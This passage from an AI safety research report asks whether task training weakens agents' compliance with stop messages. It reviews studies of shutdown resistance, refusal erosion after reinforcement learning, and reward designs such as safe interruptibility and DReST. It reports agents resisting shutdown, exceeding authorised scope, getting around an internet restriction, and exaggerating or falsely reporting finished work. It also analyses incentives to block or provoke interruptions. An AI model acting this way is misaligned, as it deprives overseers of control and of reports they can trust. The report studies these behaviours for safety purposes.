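None of the studies below runs this experiment. Several compare models before and after task training, but they measure whether the models follow format instructions or refuse harmful requests. One measures how models respond to notice of shutdown, but does not compare them before and after training.

### Mathematics training and instruction-following

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test built from 420 mathematics problems. Each problem comes with one to three extra instructions that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese, avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. A response passes only if it follows all of them. The best of 23 reasoning models passed 50.7% of the time.

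They also trained four small models with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. A second version of the training added 0.1 to the reward when a model used the markers that separate its reasoning from its answer.

| Model | Passed before training | Passed after training | Passed after training with the extra reward | Mathematics score, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
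| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 10.0% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 1.2 → 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 16.0% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 13.6 → 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion weights | 9.3% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 18.9 → 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion weights | 9.8% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 20.7 → 32.6 |

All four models followed instructions less often after the basic training. But they had followed few to begin with, and the declines were 2, 23, 4 and 8 problems out of 420. Only the second model declined much, and it kept most of its score when trained with the extra reward, even though that reward did not depend on following the user's instructions. Part of its decline may therefore have come from how it laid out its responses.

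Response length also made a difference. Fu and colleagues further trained a small reasoning model under different limits on response length. The model passed instruction-following tests 17.1% of the time before this training, 19.1% after training with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, and 14.3% after training with a limit of about 8,000. Neither run rewarded instruction-following, so a difference in how often training reinforced it can't explain the gap.

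Reasoning can also lower compliance without any change to the weights. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that prompting them to reason before answering could make them worse at following instructions, apparently because it reduced their attention to the constraints. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter model's pass rate for following instructions rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, though its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Some of what looks like a weaker disposition to obey may be a failure to attend to an instruction far back in the text.

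This problem should affect a stop message less, because the message arrives just before the agent's next action. It could affect a standing order given at the start of a long task, such as "stop if you find that the database is in use". Models follow instructions about their own reasoning particularly poorly. In *ReasonIF* (2025), every open model tested followed such instructions in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces, but the test did not compare models before and after training.

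The MathIF pass rate did not fall in a later experiment. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with about 8 billion weights, on 7,500 mathematics problems without rewarding it for following instructions. Its correct answers on MathIF rose from 35.9% to 47.2%, while its pass rate for instructions barely changed, from 25.0% to 25.3%. Its average success rate on IFEval, a general test of checkable instructions, rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the average also rose for a second model trained without that reward.

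Wei and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each IFEval prompt. Although the average rose, the share of prompts with at least one success fell by 9.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base. The model now succeeded every time on more prompts, but it also failed every time on more of them. If obedience to stop messages changed in the same way, an agent could become more obedient on average while the set of messages it never obeyed grew. Later correction episodes using those messages would not update the agent, because GRPO needs at least one success in a group.

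Wei and colleagues also trained models to follow instructions and found that this made correct answers to mathematics problems harder to sample. They compared the trained and original models token by token and found that the probabilities differed most at the first token of the response. When they made the trained models begin a response as the original would have, more problems had a correct answer among the 32 attempts. The trained models still had much of the ability, but they no longer began their answers in a way that used it. An agent whose deference had eroded like this would still be capable of stopping, and training on the first few tokens after a stop message might be enough to restore the behaviour. The mathematics results alone don't establish this, but it would be easy to test.

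Training directly on instruction-following had a much larger effect on that ability than training on mathematics did. It raised Qwen3-8B-Base's MathIF pass rate from 25.0% to 43.1%. *VerIF* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on instruction-following carried over to unfamiliar instructions and did not reduce mathematical ability.

These results are a weak guide to what would happen to a deployed agent. Wei and colleagues ran each training configuration only once. Like Fu and colleagues, they mostly started from base models, which had no separate instruction training and followed few of the instructions in MathIF. Obedience could fall much further in an agent that already obeys 99% of stop messages.

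### Refusals after training on checkable rewards

Instruction training teaches models to refuse harmful requests as well as to accept stop instructions. These are different dispositions, but task rewards usually cover neither. Researchers have measured refusal before and after task training, including in instruction-trained models.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. It rose by 24.8 points in models given supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples instead. Cho and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning preserves safety, though their results on the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, are more mixed.

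| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
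| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large falls on this set came from a mathematics model that had answered most harmful prompts harmfully before the training, so it had few refusals to lose. The instruction-trained models are closer to the agents in the argument, and all three of their rates of harmful answers rose after reinforcement learning. The largest model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is too much to be sampling error, although it hardly changed on the four smaller sets. Reinforcement learning still did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning.

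Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect preservation. They treat each way of responding to a prompt as a path. Let s be the probability that a path is safe, g the probability that it earns the reward, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the original probability of each path by a weight, w = e^(g/β), and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The change in the safety rate is then limited by

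|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's responses. If safe and unsafe paths are equally likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

The same formula applies to deference if s is the probability that the agent stops when told to. Where no reward is at stake, every path has the same weight, so s doesn't change. But the proof derives the best policy for each prompt separately, as if for the lookup-table agent, so it assumes there is none of the interference that could make task training weaken deference.

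Training agents to use tools can weaken their refusals without lowering their scores on an ordinary safety test. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search tool. On an ordinary test with harmful requests, refusal scores rose slightly, from 91.8 to 92.5 out of 100 for Qwen and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. But when conditions changed, the trained models' refusals broke down more easily than the original models' did.

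Yang and colleagues trace the brittleness to a conflict in the rewards. The models had learned in instruction training to turn a harmful request into a harmless search, but the new reward was higher for searches that closely matched the request. When they added a penalty for moving towards harmful searches, the models regained their earlier level of safety without losing accuracy. The study suggests that a model could become less reliable at deferring after task training and still pass a simple test with stop messages. To detect this, researchers would need to vary the wording and timing of the messages and the state of the task.

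In Mellum 2, by contrast, refusals clearly eroded on HarmBench, a standard test. The results on refusals suggest that task training can erode them but does not always do so, and that the erosion is not proportional to the amount of training.

### When the reward leaves a behaviour out

In a September 2026 experiment on voice agents, a useful behaviour declined because the reward did not cover it. The agent in *Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) hears a request piece by piece and can act before the speaker has finished. If someone mentions the weather in Denver and keeps talking, the agent can look up the forecast straight away. Before the final stage of reinforcement learning, the agent acted early in every episode designed to allow it.

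The first version of the reward covered correctness, thoroughness and brevity but not timing. After training with it, the agent acted early in only 21% of those episodes. When Li and Shi added a reward for timing and trained again, the agent acted early in 61% of them, and overall correctness did not change. They conclude that "whatever the reward omits, optimization trades away".

That conclusion is too broad to apply directly to deference. The agent had to decide when to act in each of those episodes, so every update could change its timing. Waiting for the end of the request also gave it more information, which may have made waiting slightly more rewarding. In the hypothetical coding run, ordinary episodes don't involve a decision about whether to stop, so any loss of obedience would have to come through transfer.

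The analogy works much better for habits that come up during ordinary work. An agent that pauses to ask permission may take longer, run out of turns or receive an answer that prevents it from finishing. If the reward depends only on the finished work, training can discourage asking in thousands of episodes that contain no correction. An agent might therefore keep obeying explicit stop messages while becoming less likely to check whether it should continue.

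The experiment also needs replication. Li and Shi acknowledge that a coding agent carried out the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction.

### Carrying on after notice of shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that some models kept working on a task after receiving notice of shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems that it had to request one at a time. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the model down.

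The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately. Even handing in its answers early counted as non-compliance. They ran 1,000 episodes under each set of conditions.

| Conditions | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| The instructions did not mention shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions mentioned a possible shutdown and told the model to comply | 84% |
| The instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else | 100% |
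| As above, and a newer model would replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown instruction came only after the task was complete | 100% |

The researchers read the model's written reasoning for the failures in the second row (16%). In every case, it included the conclusion that the model needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these failures, it also included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. Under the instructions that gave shutdown clear priority, two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 episodes each.

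Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that the instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked the model both to finish a set of problems and to comply with shutdown. In their view, the model was trying throughout to do what the user wanted but misjudged which request mattered more. The researchers add that their evidence does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and that clear instructions might not work in every setting. When Palisade clarified its own prompts, compliance rose but remained incomplete.

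One reader of Google DeepMind's analysis interpreted the same results differently. The reader suggested that a model might recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, and avoid it when its instructions leave room to do so, but comply when they are explicit because it cares more about following instructions. In this report's terms, such a model has a task drive that yields to a clear instruction. The reader expected that drive to grow as developers trained models on longer tasks, and doubted that developers could write an instruction for every situation where it might matter.

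Both interpretations count against a strict reading of premise 4, in which the task drive is stronger than deference. If it were stronger and always prevailed, clearer wording would not have brought compliance to 100%. Either deference was already stronger in these models once they recognised that it applied, or a clear instruction switched them from one goal to the other. The models complied fully after the task was complete, which suggests that unfinished work mattered, although both interpretations predict that result. A purely task-based explanation would be less plausible if models also carried on when their prompts did not stress a task.

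Even if ambiguous instructions explain the noncompliance, the argument from rare corrections may still hold. A very deferential model would stop and ask which of two conflicting instructions to follow, but years of rewards for finished work could have taught models to finish the task instead. Researchers could test this by giving the ambiguous instructions to versions of a model saved before, during and after task training. If compliance fell from each version to the next but stayed at 100% under clear instructions, task training would have changed how the model interprets an unclear order without weakening its response to a clear one.

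### Hard-to-check work as a rival explanation

In April 2026, researchers and developers who had used AI agents on long, difficult projects reported that the agents exaggerated their achievements, played down problems, and sometimes stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, some also cheated without mentioning it in their reports. Most of these accounts concerned Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The problems seemed worst when people could not judge the work with a program or a quick expert review, and milder in ordinary software tasks.

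The proposed cause is poor incentives in training. If a scorer can't distinguish a successful result from one that only looks successful, it rewards both equally, and the second is often easier to produce. Training then strengthens whatever makes work look good. How often anyone corrects the agent matters little, because more correction episodes would not remove the problem, and even a million task episodes would not create it if they were scored well.

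Some of the failures fit this explanation much better than they fit a strong task drive. An agent with a strong drive to finish should not abandon a half-completed job and describe it as done, but one that had learned to appear successful might do so whenever it expected nobody to notice. Other failures, such as taking unauthorised steps to get past an obstacle, fit both explanations.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about stop messages. A program can usually check whether an agent changed any files after being told to stop, so the reward for stopping can be accurate even when the reward for the work is not. If poor scoring is the main problem, agents should learn to obey plain stop messages well but be much less reliable at reporting their progress honestly. If rarity is the main problem, agents should obey stop messages unreliably even though compliance is easy to check.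 The full compliance in Google DeepMind's clearest condition fits the first prediction slightly better, but those models were older and the task was simple.

The evidence for poor scoring is informal. It comes from people's experience of using the models, often on work near the limit of their ability, and nobody varied the quality of the scoring while keeping everything else the same. Some failures may reflect limited ability instead. For example, Opus 4.6 seemed to leave fewer jobs unfinished than Opus 4.5, probably in large part because it could keep track of longer records. Some employees of AI companies also consider current models fairly well aligned, and point out that the models usually admit mistakes when asked directly.

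### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also described its actions less accurately than its predecessor did.

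According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, the model could continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. Jain described how difficult it is to train an agent to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

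This looks like the pattern that the argument predicts, since persistence rose as restraint fell. But at least four explanations would produce it:

- Rewards for finished work may have outnumbered rewards for stopping or asking, as the argument supposes.
- Training against laziness may have directly discouraged the model from pausing for permission, in the way that Li and Shi's agent stopped acting early. The number of correction episodes would then matter less than what ordinary episodes rewarded.
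- Scorers may have accepted misleading reports and unauthorised shortcuts because they could not detect them. This would also account for the less accurate reports.
- The model may have been no more inclined to exceed its scope than its predecessor, but better at finding ways to do so.

The published accounts don't include enough detail to distinguish between these explanations. They give no rates from the tests, no breakdown of the training mixture and no comparison between models that differed in only one respect. Successive models usually differ in data, rewards, length of training and ability at once. The published cases are also subject to a selection effect, because a model that became more persistent but stayed within its scope would not make news the way a shelved release does.

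OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, and it has records that outsiders lack. It could check whether requests for permission became rarer during training, and in which kinds of episode. It could also retrain an earlier version without the reward for persistence, or with more episodes that reward asking, and see which change restored the model's restraint.

In a separate incident the same month, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, and the company paused much of its work with its most capable models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this was a different model. Treating both incidents as evidence for one cause would assume that the two models had the same fault, which the public accounts do not establish.

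## Scoring interrupted episodes and designing rewards around interruption

When a person stops an agent partway through a training task, the developers must decide how to score the unfinished episode. Depending on how they score it, the agent can learn to accept, avoid or cause interruptions. The scoring can matter more than how often interruptions happen.

### Five scoring rules

Suppose that a task is worth a reward of 1 and that the agent always finishes it if left alone. In 10% of episodes, an overseer sends a stop message when the work is half done. At the start of each episode, the agent can do one of three things:

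- leave the stop channel alone, and comply if a message arrives
- block the channel, which takes time and cuts the reward for the finished task to 0.98
- provoke the overseer into stopping it, for example by doing something that looks dangerous

The agent can also ignore a stop message and finish the task for a reward of 1, because the scorer in this example evaluates only the finished work. The middle columns of the table give the average reward for each of the three choices.

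| Rule for a stopped episode | Reward for stopping | Leave alone and comply | Block | Provoke | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0 | Ignore stops and avoid them |
| Dropped from training | No score | 1.00 (scored episodes only) | 0.98 | No score | None in this example, but biased in others |
| Credit for progress | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Ignore and avoid, more weakly |
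| Compensation equal to the expected reward | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | None |
| Bonus for complying | 1.2 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.20 | Comply, and seek stops |

Let q be the chance of an interruption, x the reward for a stopped episode and c the cost of blocking. Compared with leaving the channel alone and complying, blocking changes the average reward by

q(1 − x) − c

If a stopped episode counts as a failure, x is 0 and blocking gains 0.08. If only one episode in 1,000 contained a stop, blocking would lose 0.019 because there would rarely be a stop to prevent. If half of all episodes contained a stop, blocking would gain 0.48. Under this rule, more frequent corrections give the agent more reason to avoid them. With full compensation, x is 1 and blocking loses 0.02 however common stops are.

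Developers can also penalise the agent for ignoring a stop message. In the hypothetical coding run, halting earns 1 and carrying on earns 0. This affects what the agent does once a message arrives, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to block the channel, since an agent that receives no message can't be penalised for ignoring it. Obeying a stop in the hypothetical run also earns slightly more than an average task. An agent that passes its tests 95% of the time would gain 0.05 on average by provoking a stop, and 0.8 on a task it passes only 20% of the time. The agent can't exploit this difference because the prompt determines whether a stop arrives, but it could if its behaviour influenced the overseer.

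Under the policy gradient, dropping an interrupted episode has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero. This can bias training, because overseers don't interrupt at random. Suppose a risky method would fail half of the time, and the overseer always steps in just before it fails. If those episodes are dropped, the risky method appears to succeed every time, and training favours it over a safe method that succeeds 90% of the time. Orseau and Armstrong warn in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

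Compensation avoids this bias if developers base it on an estimate of the expected reward at the moment of the interruption. An attempt that was about to fail then gets almost nothing. This rule is the training counterpart of an older proposal called utility indifference, which adjusts an agent's goal so that the agent always expects to do equally well whether it shuts down or continues. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) lists drawbacks of utility indifference, including that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible and so has no incentive to keep its off switch working.

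They have a different worry about agents that want to shut down, as an agent would if the bonus were large enough. Such an agent might behave badly on purpose to get someone to switch it off. It might also do serious harm to make sure nobody could ever switch it on again.

### When a human takeover counts as a penalty

Some methods for training robots go further than the failure rule and treat a human takeover as a penalty, on the assumption that people take control only when the robot is doing badly. The signal is easy to collect and often informative, because a robot that drives more safely will usually provoke fewer takeovers. But a robot can also reduce takeovers by hiding its mistakes or making it hard to intervene. If each stop in the example above carried a penalty of 1, the gain from blocking would rise from 0.08 to 0.18.

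*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes how this could happen with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The cars earn reward for reaching their destinations quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the vehicle in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes control to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam's controls still work, but he is afraid to use them because he can no longer slow down safely, even when there is snow on the road.

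The cars are a thought experiment. Their reward contains no explicit takeover penalty, but the lost speed is enough to create an incentive to avoid takeovers. Saunders and colleagues saw something similar in real training, when an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter on its actions.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose removing interruptions from the data each agent learns from, provided the agents can detect them. For agents that learn independently with lookup tables, they prove that in the remaining data, the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next are the same as if nobody had interrupted. This method keeps more of each agent's experience than discarding every interrupted episode would.

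### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong aim to remove any incentive for an agent to avoid or seek interruptions. In their opening example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Outdoor trips therefore earn about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

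To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. If π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy that an interruption imposes, such as standing still, the agent acts according to

θI · π_INT + (1 − θI) · π

Here I measures, from 0 to 1, whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π eventually does as well as the best policy for a world without further interruptions, even though interruptions have shaped its experience. θ stays below 1 during learning so that the agent can explore, but must approach 1 over time so that interruptions almost always work.

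Q-learning has this property. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in situation s, and repeatedly moves that estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards, s′ is the next situation and the maximum covers every action a′ available there. The update uses the best next action even when an interruption forces the agent to take a worse one. The warehouse robot can therefore learn how much outdoor work would earn on a day when nobody stopped it.

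Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, moves its estimate towards r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually took next. If an interruption forced that action, any resulting loss of reward lowers the estimated value of the actions that led up to it. To prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, Orseau and Armstrong use a problem with two situations and a γ of 0.5. In the first situation, nobody interrupts the agent, and it can collect a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8. It can also move to the second situation and collect 1 at every step, for a total of 2. If interruptions take effect in the second situation at least half the time, the total from moving there falls to 1.75 or less, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first. To fix this, the update can use an action drawn from the agent's own policy whenever an interruption forces the actual one.

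Policy gradients share Sarsa's weakness because they also learn from what actually happened. Under GRPO, if a stopped attempt scores 0, every token before the interruption gets a below-average advantage, including the tokens that led the agent into a situation where someone was likely to stop it. Leike and colleagues class both policy gradients and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, but say a simple modification can sometimes repair them. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all policy-search methods, the wider family that includes policy gradients, could be repaired easily.

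The guarantee for Q-learning therefore doesn't extend to language-model agents, which developers train mainly with policy gradients. Developers could instead compensate the agent for interruptions, but they would have to estimate the reward a stopped attempt would have earned. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) train a second model to predict future reward, which could supply the estimate. GRPO has no such model, so developers might have to let copies of the agent finish the interrupted task in a sandbox and average their scores. Leike and colleagues mention a similar proposal to continue an interrupted episode in simulation.

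Another difference is that interruptions in Orseau and Armstrong's theory override the agent's actions, so the agent never decides whether to comply. A language-model agent that reads "stop", however, still chooses its next token. Safe interruptibility would remove the agent's reason to avoid the message but would not teach it to halt when it reads one.

Even so, aiming for indifference greatly weakens the argument from rare corrections. In Premise 4, the agent's drive to finish its task competes with its tendency to defer. If an interruption doesn't leave the agent worse off by the standard that shaped its task drive, that drive gives it little reason to resist, and even a weak habit of complying could determine what it does. Developers would not need to make deference as strong as the task drive.

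Indifference is not ideal in every situation. Orseau and Armstrong consider an agent whose operators interrupt it for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. A good agent would take the interruption into account and arrange its work so that the break did little damage. They suggest that this case may need a completely different solution. Their proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also concern behavior in the limit, in finite environments where the agent can reach every situation and tries every action infinitely often.

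### The off-switch test

In 2017, Leike and colleagues built a small test of safe interruptibility on a grid. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Its path runs through a cell with a 50% chance of an interruption, which holds the agent in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by first stepping on a button, which makes its route longer.

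An interrupted agent finishes with about −100 points. If the direct route took 10 steps, an agent that reached the goal would score 40, so ignoring the button would average −30. Pressing the button to disable the interruption would raise the average for any detour shorter than 70 steps, so the ordinary reward strongly favours doing so. The researchers measured safety with a hidden score that counted only uninterrupted episodes, where the detour only lowers the agent's score. They warned that this score could introduce a bias if used for training.

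The two agents tested were Rainbow, an extension of a deep Q-network, and A2C, a policy-gradient method that also learns to estimate future reward. According to Thornley and colleagues' summary, Rainbow allowed the interruption and A2C learned to prevent it. This fits the theory, but it is an early result from two small networks in one environment. Neither agent could read a stop message or explain its choice, and the button gave A2C an unusually easy way to avoid interruption.

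### Rewarding neutrality about shutdown

Thornley and colleagues designed a reward for policy-gradient agents called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). It aims to make agents indifferent only to how long they run before shutdown, while still preferring to achieve more in that time. A trajectory is everything that happens from the start until shutdown.

The test environments are grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. In one, the agent has four steps by default and gets four more if it presses the button. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in the short trajectory and 3 in the long one. A conventional reward would train the agent to press the button every time.

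DReST groups several attempts at the same grid, called mini-episodes, into a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, the reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · (c / m)

and its symbols have these meanings:

- c is the value of the coin, and m is the most that the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose. Dividing by m means that a long trajectory pays no more than a short one.
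- N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the group in which the agent chose that length.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks as the agent repeats a length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two mini-episodes. In the third, the exponent is 1 for another long trajectory and −1 for a short one, so the agent receives 0.9 times the usual reward for the long trajectory or about 1.11 times the usual reward for the short one. After 10 long trajectories in a row, the factors are 0.59 and 1.69.

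The agent can't remember earlier mini-episodes or tell them apart, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random, with equal probabilities, and then collect as much as it can in the time available. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes expected reward over a meta-episode of two or more mini-episodes does this.

They measure how close an agent comes with two scores. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. An agent that always took a coin worth 1 when it could have reached one worth 2 would score 0.5. Neutrality is the entropy of its choices,

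−Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that it chooses length l. With two lengths, neutrality ranges from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same one, to 1 for an even split. A split of 62% to 38% scores 0.96, and a split of 79% to 21% scores about 0.74.

In the first experiments, each agent used a lookup table and trained in one of nine grids. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and they didn't need many more mini-episodes to collect coins effectively than agents trained on a conventional reward. These results show that ordinary training can find the policy the proof describes, but experiments with lookup tables can't show whether it generalises.

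In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural network agents on 976 grids, many of them rotated, reflected or shifted copies of the same designs, and tested generalisation on 200 grids based on new designs. They also turned the problem into multiple-choice questions for language models, which were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct according to a forum post about the paper. One question describes two coins and a button that gives the model more time, then lists five combinations of pressing the button and collecting a coin. A perfect model would choose the best short option half the time and the best long option the other half.

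| Agent trained with DReST | Usefulness | Neutrality | Usefulness compared with conventional reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11% higher |
| Neural network, A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 | 18% higher |
| Fine-tuned language model | 1.0 | 0.96 | Equal |

Cullen and colleagues suggest that the neural networks did better than conventionally trained ones because choosing at random kept them from overfitting to the training grids. The language-model result is less informative about agents, because a model can learn to spread its answers between two lettered options without becoming neutral about shutdown during a long coding task.

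According to Thornley and colleagues, an agent that chooses randomly between trajectory lengths in the grids would not necessarily resist shutdown half of the time elsewhere. Each action in the grids fixes the length exactly, whereas actions in the wider world only change the probabilities of different lengths. They argue that a neutral agent would never give up anything to change those probabilities. If disabling an off switch used up one coin, the agent would leave the switch alone, because disabling it would mean one coin fewer whether the trajectory was short or long.

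### Whether neutrality removes the imbalance

DReST applies its discount in every mini-episode, so the agent practices neutrality as often as it practices its task, and training does not depend on rare correction episodes. If every prompt in the hypothetical coding run offered a choice of running times, all one million episodes could train neutrality, compared with the 1,000 that train stopping. GRPO already provides part of the structure DReST needs, because it samples several attempts at the same prompt, each without access to the others.

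This would remove the imbalance in counts for one disposition, neutrality about running time. But an ordinary coding prompt doesn't let the agent choose how long it runs, so developers would have to add that choice, such as a command that delays shutdown by an hour. They would also need to estimate the best possible result for each running time, which is much harder for writing software than for collecting coins. Cullen and colleagues note that a rough estimate is enough to make the agent's choice somewhat random, and the wider argument may not require more than that.

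A neutral agent may also ignore an instruction to stop. The argument that it won't resist shutdown assumes that resisting takes time or effort. Disabling a physical switch does, but a language-model agent can ignore a line of text with almost no effort, and neutrality alone gives it no reason to halt. Developers could use a switch that ends the process directly, or they could separately train the agent to obey stop messages, in which case the number of correction episodes would matter again. DReST also covers only shutdown, so an agent could be perfectly neutral about how long it runs and still resist a change to its instructions.

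The method depends somewhat less on how often training reinforces deference and more on whether the learned behavior transfers to deployment. For it to transfer, an agent has to treat a real shutdown as the same kind of event as the end of a training episode. The test on unseen grids is encouraging, but those grids differ from the training grids far less than a company's servers would.

### What neutrality costs

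In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that neutrality can make agents much less useful. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. The reasoning fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does the best it can for each possible running time but ignores that it could choose to run for longer.

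Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short trajectory and 10 in a long one. A neutral agent averages 5.5 coins, while a conventional agent collects 10. Thorstad points out that this loss grows without limit as the long trajectory becomes more valuable. But the loss as a share of the best possible result depends on the number of trajectory lengths. An otherwise perfect neutral agent collects at least half of the best possible result when there are two lengths, but could collect as little as a tenth when there are 10. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with others that ran for the same time.

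Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues are aware of the difference. They write that the expected number of coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but that an agent could do well by that measure only by preferring longer trajectories, a preference they are trying to train out because it could lead to resistance. They also have a partial answer for agents outside the grids, where each action leaves it uncertain how long the agent will run. An agent that meets their conditions would then act roughly like a person who was sure they could not affect their chance of dying at any moment. It would not choose at random whether to quit, and could work well for as long as it ran.

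That answer covers most office work, where someone else keeps the computers running. Thorstad's objection is stronger for agents that must keep themselves running to be useful, such as a remote robot that has to conserve its battery. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot has no reason to use effort or resources to prevent one.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) raises a different problem, that very unlikely events could dominate a neutral agent's choices. Under the formal condition, the agent compares options by adding up their values across running times, without weighting them by probability. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance of a short run. Option X is worth 10 in a short run and 0 in a long one, while option Y is worth 1 in a short run and 20 in a long one. The sums are 10 and 21, so the agent chooses Y, although X has an expected value of 9.99 and Y only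 1.02. Cullen and colleagues note that the agent need not give every running time equal weight, so training could reduce the problem by giving long runs less weight. But weights that suited one set of probabilities could be wrong for another.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks of solving it this way. He distinguishes what an agent prefers by default from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system that cares about people's wishes could work the same way, without being neutral about how long it runs. As partial support, he cites Palisade Research's tests of 13 models. After an instruction to allow shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, although Grok 4 still resisted in 72%.

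The comparison with the dog describes the agent that developers want but doesn't explain how to train one. The argument from rare corrections gives a reason training might not produce that agent, and the results for Grok 4 show that an instruction to stop isn't always enough. Thorstad's objection is more convincing as a reason to try methods that take fewer resources first.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

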